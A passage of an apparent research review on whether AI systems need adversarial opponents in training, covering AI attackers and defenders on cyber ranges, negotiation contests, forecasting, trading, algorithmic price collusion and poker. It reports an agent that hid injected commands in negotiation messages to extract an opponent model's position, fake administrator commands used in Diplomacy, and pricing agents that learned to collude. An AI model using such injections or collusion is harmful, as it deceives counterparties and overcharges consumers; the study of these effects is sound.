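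The two defenders did almost equally well, although alias2-mini had captured no flags as the attacker. If a model that attacks so poorly can set up a good defence in a few minutes, the defence probably works by making the system harder to break into rather than by outwitting an opponent.

The second set of tests used two larger exercises from CYBER RANGES, one based on a company and the other on a military scenario with two organisations. Defenders got a 30-minute head start, and the runs had no fixed length.

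| Exercise | Defender | Duration | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first run | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None, second run | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | About 48 h over several sessions | All 15, and one more |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
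| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

The 55% figure appears to come from the company exercise, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11 when Opus 4.6 was defending. But the attacker had also taken only 6 in its first undefended run, when some of the machines crashed. Against Opus 4.6, the attacker still gained control of the company's central accounts, though this took about three times as long as in the better undefended run. Against alias2-mini, the attacker did as well as with no defender.

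In the military exercise, the attacker had far less time when a defender was present, because the researchers stopped each defended run once it stopped making progress. In one undefended session of about four hours, the attacker took only 3 machines. The researchers also credit the network's existing protections for alias2-mini's success, since that defender had put many of its new rules in the wrong places. Each pairing was run only once, so chance could explain a good part of the differences.

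Parts of these longer runs were strategic. In the military exercise, the attacker set off more than 4,000 alerts in 32 minutes. Opus 4.6 noticed them and shut the attacker out within another 16 minutes, and the attacker spent the next six hours failing to get back in. On an undefended range, setting off those alerts would have had no consequences for the attacker. In the company exercise, Opus 4.6 changed the network's passwords but left its own monitoring system poorly protected, and the attacker found the new passwords in the monitoring records. Both models could evidently respond to an opponent to some extent without having trained against each other.

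Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult as models improve, because attackers and defenders will improve together. They cite an earlier contest, run by some of the same researchers, in which AI attackers and defenders did about equally well. But alias2-mini was useless at attacking and sometimes excellent at defending, so the two seem to need different skills, which may not improve at the same rate.

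The study measures what happens when an opponent is present during a test, but it doesn't show whether training against one would help. To find out, researchers would have to train one attacker on defended networks and another on undefended ones, then test both against a defender that neither had faced.

### Attack improved, evasion did not

If the strategic part of security requires training against opponents, models that mostly practise on static targets should improve faster at finding flaws than at avoiding detection. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* fit that prediction.

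| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware, 226 tasks | 15% | 38% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Narrow tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Narrow tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Narrow tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products while attempting the first set of tasks. Evasion was the only category that showed essentially no improvement, although it had the most room to improve among the narrow tasks.

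Much of this could be because there were only 22 narrow tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, and it always succeeded at the other two types, so the two tasks it never solved must both have tested evasion. If a third of the 22 tasks tested evasion, that would be about seven, and the two unsolved ones would limit the evasion average to around 71%. Learning to solve one more task reliably would have raised that average by about 14 percentage points, so it could have stayed flat because the next possible increase was large.

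Training could also have favoured flaw-finding for reasons unrelated to opponents. A program can check whether an attack on a piece of software worked, which makes this skill convenient to train. Realistic detection systems are harder to obtain, and a developer might prefer not to make its models better at avoiding them. If the detectors in Irregular's tasks follow fixed rules, a model could learn to pass the tasks by practising against those same detectors, without an adaptive opponent. The result is therefore only weak evidence that training against opponents is necessary.

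AISI also tested the same two models on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved that range and GPT-6 Astra always did, although their evasion scores were almost identical. The difference on Zero Energy was therefore probably not due to a better ability to hide, as one would expect on a network with strong security controls but no active defenders.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is weak evidence about how the model would fare against opponents, since a hardened system can be as static as a weak one. The failures may only reflect the current limit of the model's technical skill. They are also consistent with AISI's result, because Zero Energy had some protections switched off and a configuration flaw.

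### Defenders that learn in simulated networks

Researchers have been training network defenders by reinforcement learning for years, mostly in simulations. CybORG is a widely used simulator, and the CAGE challenges are public competitions based on it. In these competitions, the defender loses points when an attacker compromises machines or when the defender disrupts normal work unnecessarily.

In most of this research, the attacker follows a script. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example that uses the first two CAGE challenges. The simulated network has 13 machines, and each game lasts 100 steps. One attacker heads straight for the most important server, while the other explores more of the network first. The defender has 54 possible actions in the first challenge (two for the whole network and four for each of the 13 machines) and 145 in the second.

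Martinez and colleagues sped up the defender's training by occasionally asking a language model for advice. The defender earned a small bonus for actions that matched the advice, and it played without the language model after training. In the second challenge, where zero is the best score, it finished with an average score of −17.9 against the direct attacker, compared with −21.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Against the exploring attacker, the scores were −28.6 and −30.4.

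The defender improved against attackers whose behaviour it had ample opportunity to learn. The researchers even tailored the language model's instructions to how each attack script behaved. A good score in these tests gives little reason to expect success against an attacker who behaves differently.

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training an attacker against defenders of this kind. In the attacker, a language model with 7 billion parameters reads a summary of an earlier simulated attack and writes a new plan. A second language model turns the plan into a program, which plays a full game against the defender. The result of the game is the first model's reward, while the second model and the defender stay fixed.

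In the fourth CAGE challenge, the trained attacker worsened the scores of four leading defenders by an average of 628%, compared with the standard scripted attacker. At that average, a defender that lost 100 points to the script would lose about 728 to the trained attacker. In CyberWheel, another simulator, the trained attacker cut the defender's reward by more than 99%. It had learned behaviour that the scripts never showed, such as avoiding decoys the defender set up to catch intruders.

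The small trained attacker also beat frontier-scale models at this task. Practice against a defender can apparently outweigh a large advantage in general ability, at least in a simulation unlike anything in a general-purpose model's training data. The defenders reacted during each game but did not learn between games, so the attacker was learning something close to a best response to fixed strategies. Masukawa and colleagues know of no earlier work that used reinforcement learning to train a language model directly against an active defender.

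Defenders trained on scripts failed, but that doesn't prove that defenders trained alongside a learning attacker would withstand attacks. In the Go experiments, new attackers kept beating programs even after several rounds of such training. A script is a much weaker training opponent than a copy of a strong Go program, though, so network defenders should gain more from a better opponent.

There is less evidence on joint training. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe an extension of Microsoft's simulator CyberBattleSim in which defenders trained jointly with attackers became better at withstanding sophisticated attackers. They also describe a comparison of several methods for training attackers and defenders against each other, in which reinforcement learning combined with evolutionary search produced the strongest attackers. These findings favour joint training, but the warning from Go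 applies to them too.

For a fair comparison, researchers would train two defenders for equally long, one against scripted attacks and the other alongside an attacker that also learns. They would then freeze both defenders and train a new attacker against each. If both defenders failed badly, joint training would have added little protection. If only the defender trained on scripted attacks did, that would be some of the clearest evidence in any strategic domain that safety requires adaptive opponents during training.

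### From simulations to real networks

Even a clear winner in such a comparison might not be much use on a real network. In the CAGE simulations, a defender can "restore" a machine by choosing one action, whereas a real defender has to work out which commands to run, on software that may not respond as expected. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that the simulated networks contain tens of machines at most and that skills learned with such simplified actions don't transfer to working systems. The language models in their study operated real software, which avoided this problem, but they had no training against an opponent.

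Ranges that run real software on virtual machines are more realistic than pure simulations, but slower and more expensive. Researchers at the technology company Thales built one and used it to train a neural network that detects attacks in network traffic. Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, report that it scored 0.88 out of 1 on traffic like that in its training data. The score combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

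The detector's performance collapsed when the ordinary background traffic changed. In one version of the network, web browsers sent many harmless requests that went unanswered, which raised the share of one type of traffic from 20% to 90%. Hürten and colleagues call such shifts minor, though this one seems larger than that. The detector failed even though no attacker had adapted to it. It was a classifier, so the result doesn't carry over directly to defenders that choose actions. It does show that a security system can fail on an unfamiliar network for reasons that training against opponents wouldn't fix unless the training also varied the network.

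Realism and practice against opponents are therefore hard to combine cheaply. Masukawa and colleagues collected more than 13,000 recorded games to train their attacker, which is easy in a fast simulator. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 13,000 runs would cost about $2.2 million, not including the cost of a defender. A large AI developer could afford that, but most academic groups that publish this research could not.

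## Records of bargaining contests, forecasting and trading

Contests and markets already have real rivals, whereas the designers of a cyber range have to create them. A good record in a contest or market shows that a system succeeded against competing people or programs, but it rarely shows why. A trading firm's profits could come from practice against simulated rivals, better data or faster computers, and the firm has strong reasons to keep the explanation secret. Winners also publicise their results more than losers do, and if enough people enter a contest, someone will do well by luck.

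A contest score also depends on who else entered, and most contests end before the losers can study the winner and return with a strategy to beat it. These records are therefore better evidence of an entry's average performance than of how hard it is to exploit. They are most informative when all the entrants use the same model or when the organisers publish how the entries work.

### Bargaining between AI agents

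*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of this kind, run by researchers at MIT. The 253 entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between the agents in general ability or training could not decide the result. The agents negotiated with each other about 120,000 times, over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy or the terms of a job. The tenancy and job negotiations involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

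Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often, and this earned them more points overall in the tenancy and job negotiations. When a negotiation ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less than others and dominant agents earned more. For example, an agent that earns 50 points per deal and closes 80% of its negotiations would average 40 points per negotiation, while one that earns 60 points per deal but closes only half would average 30.

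Because the entrants chose their own instructions, the warm agents may have differed from the rest in other ways too. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a more controlled test, in which researchers set an agent's warmth and dominance in small steps and hold them constant from one negotiation to the next.

Inject+Voss, the agent that claimed the most value for itself, hid commands in its messages. The opposing model treated these as its own instructions and revealed its bargaining position. This trick would not work on a person. If the opponent later made a worse offer than the position it had revealed, the agent replied "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation trainer Chris Voss. The agent's creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation systems to large corporations. The agent did not win overall, because the ranking also counted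 opponents' satisfaction, on which it scored in the bottom 4%.

The overall winner told the model to prepare for each negotiation by writing down its goals, its limits, the other side's likely priorities and several possible strategies. The instructions also included safeguards to stop opponents from extracting these notes. This agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value created, the 93rd for the value it claimed and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction.

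Success in this contest depended on the agents' instructions, which practice against rivals had helped to shape. Entrants could run their agents against others in a test environment, and after receiving results from a preliminary round they had five days to revise. The model itself learned nothing, but the entrants did, and their instructions went through something like adversarial training. Textbooks on human negotiation could have taught entrants about preparation and warmth, but not how to use or block hidden commands, and the leading agents did one or the other.

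The contest gives less information about bargaining with people. In a separate part of it, 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents, but Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that ranking the agents reliably would require at least 100 negotiations per agent.

General ability can matter when agents run on different models. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) examines AI agents that negotiate for consumers and businesses. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), reviewing research on such markets, reports large performance differences between agents, some of which overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals. Overspending is a mistake even if the seller is not trying to cause it, so avoiding it does not require strategic skill. A simple program could prevent it by blocking unaffordable offers.

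### Forecasting without an opponent

Estimating the chance that a company will go public before March is not itself a strategic problem, even though the company's decision is strategic, because the company doesn't change its plans in response to the forecast. The outcome settles the question much as a proof checker would, and developers can train a model on thousands of past questions with known answers, without any opponent.

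In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that no AI had won it before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that about a month before the contest ended, a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches and thinks they don't establish that the bots are as good as the best people.

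Metaculus, the forecasting platform behind the Cup, also runs a more careful comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. To score a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. If the bots gave the outcome 49% and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots would score about −20. The table gives the average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

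| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result, on questions from May to August, is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine of ten in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July on a different test, ForecastBench.

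The leading bots are mostly general-purpose models with a research program around them. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that this program, called a scaffold, guides the model through a long process with prompts, tools and advice about when to delegate. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring contest for bots, searches for news through several services at once, makes forecasts with existing models and combines the results of several runs. Metaculus, which reports this description from the bot's maker, warns that it may not explain the bot's success.

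Metaculus also entered 65 bots of its own that shared one simple prompt and differed mainly in the underlying model. Bots of this type had finished in the top ten in every earlier tournament, and one based on OpenAI's o1 came first in early 2025. In spring 2026 none reached the top ten, and only one made the top 20. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers after an earlier round and concluded that scaffolds matter more once everyone has access to frontier models. The models are also improving, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised systems.

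None of these descriptions includes training against rival forecasters. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do, and estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, his company's agent read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. The models in the persuasion trials seemed to have a similar advantage over the debaters.

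### When a trader's own orders move the price

The startup Samaya has an AI that predicts companies' quarterly earnings. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that the AI beat analysts' estimates in 40 of 50 cases. If each case had been a coin toss, a result this good would occur about once in 84,000 attempts. But profiting from such forecasts requires trading on them, and a large trade changes the price.

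Suppose past records show that on certain days a share cost $100.00 at noon and $100.50 at the close. In a test on these records, a strategy that buys at noon and sells at the close earns 50 cents per share, however many shares it buys. In a real market, a large buyer uses up the cheapest offers first and then pays more. Suppose buying 10,000 shares raises the price by 10 cents, selling 10,000 lowers it by 10 cents, and the effect of the noon purchase wears off by the close.

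If a trader buys 50,000 shares and pushes the price from $100.00 to $100.50, the trader pays $100.25 per share on average. Selling them pushes the price back down to $100.00, so the trader receives the same average and makes no profit.

| Shares bought and sold | Profit in the test on past prices | Profit in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $500 | $490 |
| 25,000 | $12,500 | $6,250 |
| 50,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
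| 100,000 | $50,000 | −$50,000 |

The past prices were recorded in a market where this trader wasn't trading, so they don't include the market's response to the trader's orders. The same gap kept Row from learning which game it was in.

In this example the market reacts by a fixed rule, so a learner could find the most profitable size, 25,000 shares, in a simulator that used the right rule. Rivals make the problem strategic. If other traders notice that someone always buys at noon on these days, they can buy at 11.30 and raise the noon price to $100.50. No trade size is then profitable, even though the forecast of the closing price was correct.

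Small traders can avoid much of this. The founder of a forecasting startup told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for betting on events. Another founder told him that their system was beating the stock market by 25%. A $35 account can profit from forecasting skill alone because its orders barely affect prices, but a $2 million account in the same markets may not. These cases are a poor guide to how often such systems succeed, because founders whose systems lost money had less reason to tell him.

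### Trading contests between language models

In the first season of the Alpha Arena contest, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the aim as testing whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance and no special training. The table shows the final balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

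| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together, the models lost about 30% of their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a slightly larger loss for GPT-5, 63%, and says all six models worked from the same prompts. Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini, which finished in three of the bottom four places, bet on falling prices more often than the others.

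The contest is weak evidence about strategic skill. The accounts were too small to move the price of a major cryptocurrency, so the contest mainly tested forecasting and risk control. A single 17-day run is also too short to separate skill from luck. All six models are now more than a year old, and when the contest ran, bots were still well behind professional forecasters.

Newer tests are designed to correct some of these faults. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) criticises most studies for covering few assets and short periods and using unverified data. It introduces Agent Market Arena, which tests agents continuously in several markets. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) also uses live markets, because static tests do not show how a model makes decisions under uncertainty. Live prices also can't have been memorised during training. But a live test with small or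 imaginary orders still leaves out the market's response to the trader.

### Market makers trained against an adversary

Even a small market maker faces strategic problems. It continuously offers to buy an asset at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. When customers take both offers, it earns the difference, called the spread. Suppose it offers to buy at $99 and sell at $101. A customer who knows the price is about to rise to $103 will buy at $101, and the market maker loses $2. The customers most eager to trade may therefore be the ones it should avoid.

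Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated market makers with and without an adversary. The adversary controlled the price trend, how often customers arrived, and how quickly they lost interest as the offers got worse. It could change these features at each of 200 steps, within fixed limits, and it gained whatever the market maker lost. In runs without an adversary, the features stayed constant or took random values at the start of each run.

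The adversary learned to push the price down whenever the market maker held the asset, and up whenever the market maker had sold units it still had to buy back. At the strongest downward trend, a market maker that held 10 units throughout a run would lose 50 units of money, about three quarters of what a market maker typically earned. The market maker therefore learned to keep its holdings close to zero.

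The table shows results in the constant market. The last column divides average final wealth by its standard deviation, so a higher number means more wealth relative to risk.

| Training market | Average final wealth | Standard deviation | Reward for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 |
| Random | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 |
| Adversary controls customer arrivals only | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 |
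| Adversary controls the trend only | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 |
| Adversary controls all three features | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 |
| Random, with a penalty for holdings | 64.0 | 6.7 | 9.54 |

Spooner and Savani report that market makers trained against an adversary that controlled the trend did better than the others in constant, random and adversarial markets. Training against the full adversary almost halved the risk and reduced average wealth by only 3%.

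But the last row of the table shows that a designer could get nearly the same result in the constant market without an adversary, by penalising the market maker for large holdings. The designer has to know in advance that large holdings are the danger, whereas the adversary learned this without being told. An adversary that controlled only customer arrivals did not help, because it kept customers away and the market maker had no useful defence to learn.

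Spooner and Savani intend the adversary as a stand-in for other traders who want to profit at the market maker's expense. Real traders have less power, since they can't set the trend directly or see exactly what the market maker holds. But they can do things the adversary couldn't, such as disguising a large order as many small ones.

Later researchers have varied the opponent. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) describes one study in which an adversary shifts the market maker's quoted prices, and others in which the learner competes with a professional market maker. *Robust Market Making* (2025) builds on Spooner and Savani's method but lets the market maker decline to quote a price, which is a defence against a better-informed trader.

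### Learning to keep prices high

Spooner and Savani's adversary always gained from the market maker's losses, but rival sellers are in a mixed-motive game. Each gains by taking customers from the others, but all of them gain if prices stay high. Training rival sellers against each other can therefore teach them to collude.

Suppose two shops earn 10 each per round if both charge a high price and 6 each if both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 15 in that round. If the rival never reacts, undercutting is the best choice in every round. But if the rival responds by charging the low price for the next two rounds, the first shop gains 5 and then loses at least 4 in each of those rounds, so it does better to keep its price high.

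Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple learning algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Each algorithm kept a table of how profitable each possible price had been, given both sellers' prices in the previous round. In their main example with two sellers, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.92. Across a wide range of settings, the sellers' profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

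When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too. Both then returned to high prices over the next several rounds. The algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, which made the high prices stable. Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds on average. That is far more than a real shop could run as live experiments, but a developer could run them in a simulator.

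In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) found similar behaviour among simulated traders with private information about an asset's value. Large orders push the price towards that value and reduce everyone's profit, so the traders earn more collectively if each places smaller orders. When others did little random trading, the algorithms learned to treat an unusual price movement as a sign that someone had traded too aggressively, and punished it by trading aggressively themselves.

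When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms traded cautiously for a different reason. An aggressive order sometimes lost heavily through bad luck, and the algorithm then rarely tried one again. Because all the traders learned in the same way, they all became too cautious and earned more than they would have in competition. They did not need to punish or understand one another for this to happen.

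A profitable record can therefore hide a weakness. A trader who had not learned alongside these algorithms could trade more aggressively and take some of their profits, and the cautious ones would have no strategy for punishing it. To find out how well an algorithm competes, a developer would have to test it against such a trader.

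## What general-purpose models would need

A developer who wants a general-purpose model to negotiate or trade well could first try three alternatives to training it against opponents: using the model as it is, connecting it to a specialised program, or having it simulate the opponent before each move. All three avoid the risk that competitive training will teach the model something unwanted, but they may leave it less skilled.

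### Diplomacy without special training

*Democratizing Diplomacy* measures how well language models play the full game, including negotiation, without being trained on it. The software describes the board in text and lists every legal order. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. A model's score was the last year it reached, up to 1925, plus its number of supply centres and a bonus for winning early.

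Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored highest. But the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, even though the instructions listed the legal ones.

Negotiation did not clearly help the strongest player. When no one could send messages, o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, worth about three supply centres. With messages, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory.

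Better instructions made a large difference. Another small model, Mistral-Small, at first ordered 59% of its units to hold still. More aggressive instructions, which described holding still as a sure way to lose, cut this to 24%. With these aggressive instructions, Devstral-Small won 9 of 10 games as France, up from 3 of 10. Poor results from an untrained model can reflect poor instructions. But constant attack may work mainly against passive opponents, and a stronger player might punish it.

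In a separate test, models playing Turkey tried to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument. Faking a command from an administrator succeeded about as often as the best of these methods and shifted relationships more than twice as far. As in the bargaining contest at MIT, a trick that works on language models may be weak evidence of skill with people.

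These scores can't be compared with Cicero's, because Cicero played against people and these models played against a small language model. Poker is a better measure of how far general-purpose models are from a specialised system.

### Poker without special training

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program owned by a company that sells poker-training software. The program learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself. Each model played 5,000 hands, and a statistical correction removed much of the luck from the results.

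*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) later tested newer models against the same program, with and without help from expert rules. The table combines results from both papers, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Most figures have a standard error between 20 and 45.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | −57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert rules | −80 |
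| GPT-5.5 | −132 |
| Expert rules without a language model | −132 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 |
| Slumbot, winner of the 2018 computer poker championship | −194 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | −646 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 |

GPT-5.5 was well behind GTO Wizard AI, the specialised program. Its losing margin was similar to that of the four human specialists Libratus beat in 2017 by 147 milli-big-blinds per hand, though the opponents were different. GPT-5.5 also lost no more than Slumbot, a program built entirely for this game. The gap between general-purpose models and GTO Wizard AI had shrunk by about 90% since GPT-4. Both tests predate GPT-6 Astra.

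Some of the remaining losses come from simple errors. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but wrote that it had nothing.

The rules in Li and colleagues' system correct many such errors. A conventional program classifies the hand, the shared cards and the betting so far, and looks up advice for that situation. It also limits how many large bets the system may make or call with a hand of that strength. The language model then chooses from a short list of reasonable actions. The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and combining them more than halved the loss.

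Li and colleagues call the system free of training and solvers, which is accurate only for how it runs. The experts who wrote the rules had learned partly from solvers, and language models' training text includes solver analyses. Some of the skill therefore comes from earlier self-play, as it did for the chess network that copied Stockfish.

The results also give little evidence of how safe the models are against an opponent who studies them. GTO Wizard AI plays close to an equilibrium and doesn't adjust to its opponent. It wins money when opponents make moves that lose against perfect play but, like the even mix in rock-paper-scissors, doesn't exploit predictable habits. Provost and colleagues found such habits in the models. When the other player opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent would know when to fold. They consider the models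 likely to be highly exploitable but did not train an attacker to test this.

Public game arenas mostly compare general-purpose models with each other. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played each other over 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. *Poker Arena* ran 50 sessions of 1,000 hands with seven models and scored them on nine skills, including how well they sized their bets. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a two-player poker tournament for leading models. A model can top such a ranking by exploiting the others' mistakes, so a high rank doesn't show how close its play is to a specialised program's.

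### Calling a solver

A developer can also train a separate program against opponents. The language model then only has to learn when to call the program and how to use its answer.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, built such a system from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on several thousand worked examples of calls to a solver, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for making a successful call, writing its answer in the right format and choosing the solver's move.

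They also tried to improve how well the model plays when it can't consult a solver. One version learned to imitate expert reasoning and then practised against copies of itself. Another also started by imitating expert reasoning, but then received a reward for each move based on regrets a solver had calculated. The table shows the chips won or lost over 100 games against solver-based programs. Leduc hold'em is a simplified game with a small deck.

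| Version of the model | Leduc hold'em | Limit Texas hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −68.5 | −101.0 |
| Imitation, then self-play | −103.5 | – |
| Imitation, then rewards from a solver | −34.0 | −70.2 |
| Calling a solver during play | −3.0 | −5.0 |

With the solver, the small model almost broke even. Dai and colleagues attribute its remaining losses to occasional failed calls. But a player can win or lose up to 99 chips in a single game of limit hold'em, so luck could account for much of the difference between some versions.

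Self-play made the model worse at Leduc hold'em, though it had worked in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game. In self-play the model learned only from the result of each game, whereas the solver could evaluate every move. For a weak learner in a game with a lot of luck, detailed feedback from a program that has already been through competitive training may be more useful than an opponent.

Cicero similarly divided the work between its planning networks and its language model. This approach suits any contest whose rules and payoffs someone can write down. A strong coding model might even write the solver. The self-play would then happen inside a program the model runs during the task, and the model's own training would need no opponents.

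To use a solver in most negotiations, someone has to guess what the other side wants, what it could do instead of agreeing and how it will react to a threat. If those guesses are wrong, the solver will find an equilibrium of the wrong game.

### Simulating the opponent

Another approach is to model the particular opponent during the negotiation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* for pairs of language models that negotiate with each other repeatedly. No model's parameters change.

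In one experiment, past experience alone didn't help much. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained over 20 sales and could see the records of their earlier ones. Their results in the last five sales were usually about the same as in the first five.

The researchers' method adapts fictitious play, in which a player responds to the average of an opponent's past behaviour. In a simple game, the player can count how often the opponent has made each move. People and language models rarely send exactly the same message twice, so counting doesn't work in a negotiation. The method replaces the counts with a language model that imitates the opponent:

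1. A language model reads the records of past negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and takes the opponent's role. When it is unsure how the opponent would react, it predicts a reply that favours the negotiator, which encourages the negotiator to try new approaches.
2. The negotiator thinks of five different strategies and writes a possible next message for each.
3. For each message, the negotiator plays out the rest of the negotiation against the simulated opponent and records the final reward.
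4. The negotiator sends the message that led to the highest reward, then repeats the process on its next turn.

Suppose a buyer can pay up to $63, and in the records a seller opens at $60 and drops the price by $2 after each refusal. The seller is now asking for $58. Accepting would earn the buyer $5. If the simulated seller comes down to $52 after three more refusals, the buyer would earn $11 by continuing to refuse, so the buyer refuses.

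The main experiments used two games. In one, a buyer and a seller agreed on a price between the seller's cost of $43 and the buyer's limit of $63. In the other, each player held 25 units of a resource they valued at 0.5 per unit and 5 units of another they valued at 2.5. The two players' values were the reverse of each other, so each would gain 50 if they swapped their 25 units.

The table shows how much two methods raised the average reward of three models compared with ordinary prompting. Llama 3.3 has no separate reasoning mode. The two games use different reward scales, so gains can be compared only within a column.

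| Model and method | As buyer | As seller | Exchange, moving first | Exchange, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning mode | +2.0 | −1.5 | +27.5 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, simulated opponent | +3.0 | +2.8 | +30.7 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3, reasoning mode | −0.4 | +11.2 | −7.2 | +16.9 |
| Qwen3, simulated opponent | +10.0 | +18.5 | +9.0 | +29.7 |
| Llama 3.3, simulated opponent | +4.8 | +14.7 | +13.3 | +6.1 |

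Simulating the opponent was the best method tested in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and role, though some of its leads were tiny. Liu and colleagues also told the models to go through the same steps in a single long chain of reasoning. This did worse than the version run by an outside program in 11 of the 12 cases, and worse than ordinary prompting in three. The models evidently had the knowledge to predict an opponent but used it reliably only when an outside program organised the steps.

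The method depends on how accurate the simulated opponent is. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the simulation gets the probability of any set of replies wrong by at most *ε* on each of the opponent's turns. Liu and colleagues prove that when the best strategy against the simulation is used against the real opponent, its reward falls short of the best achievable by at most *ε* times the number of those turns. With five turns and *ε* = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.1. But the bound requires the simulation to be accurate in every situation that could arise, including those missing from the records. A learner that relies on logs has the same problem with untested deviations.

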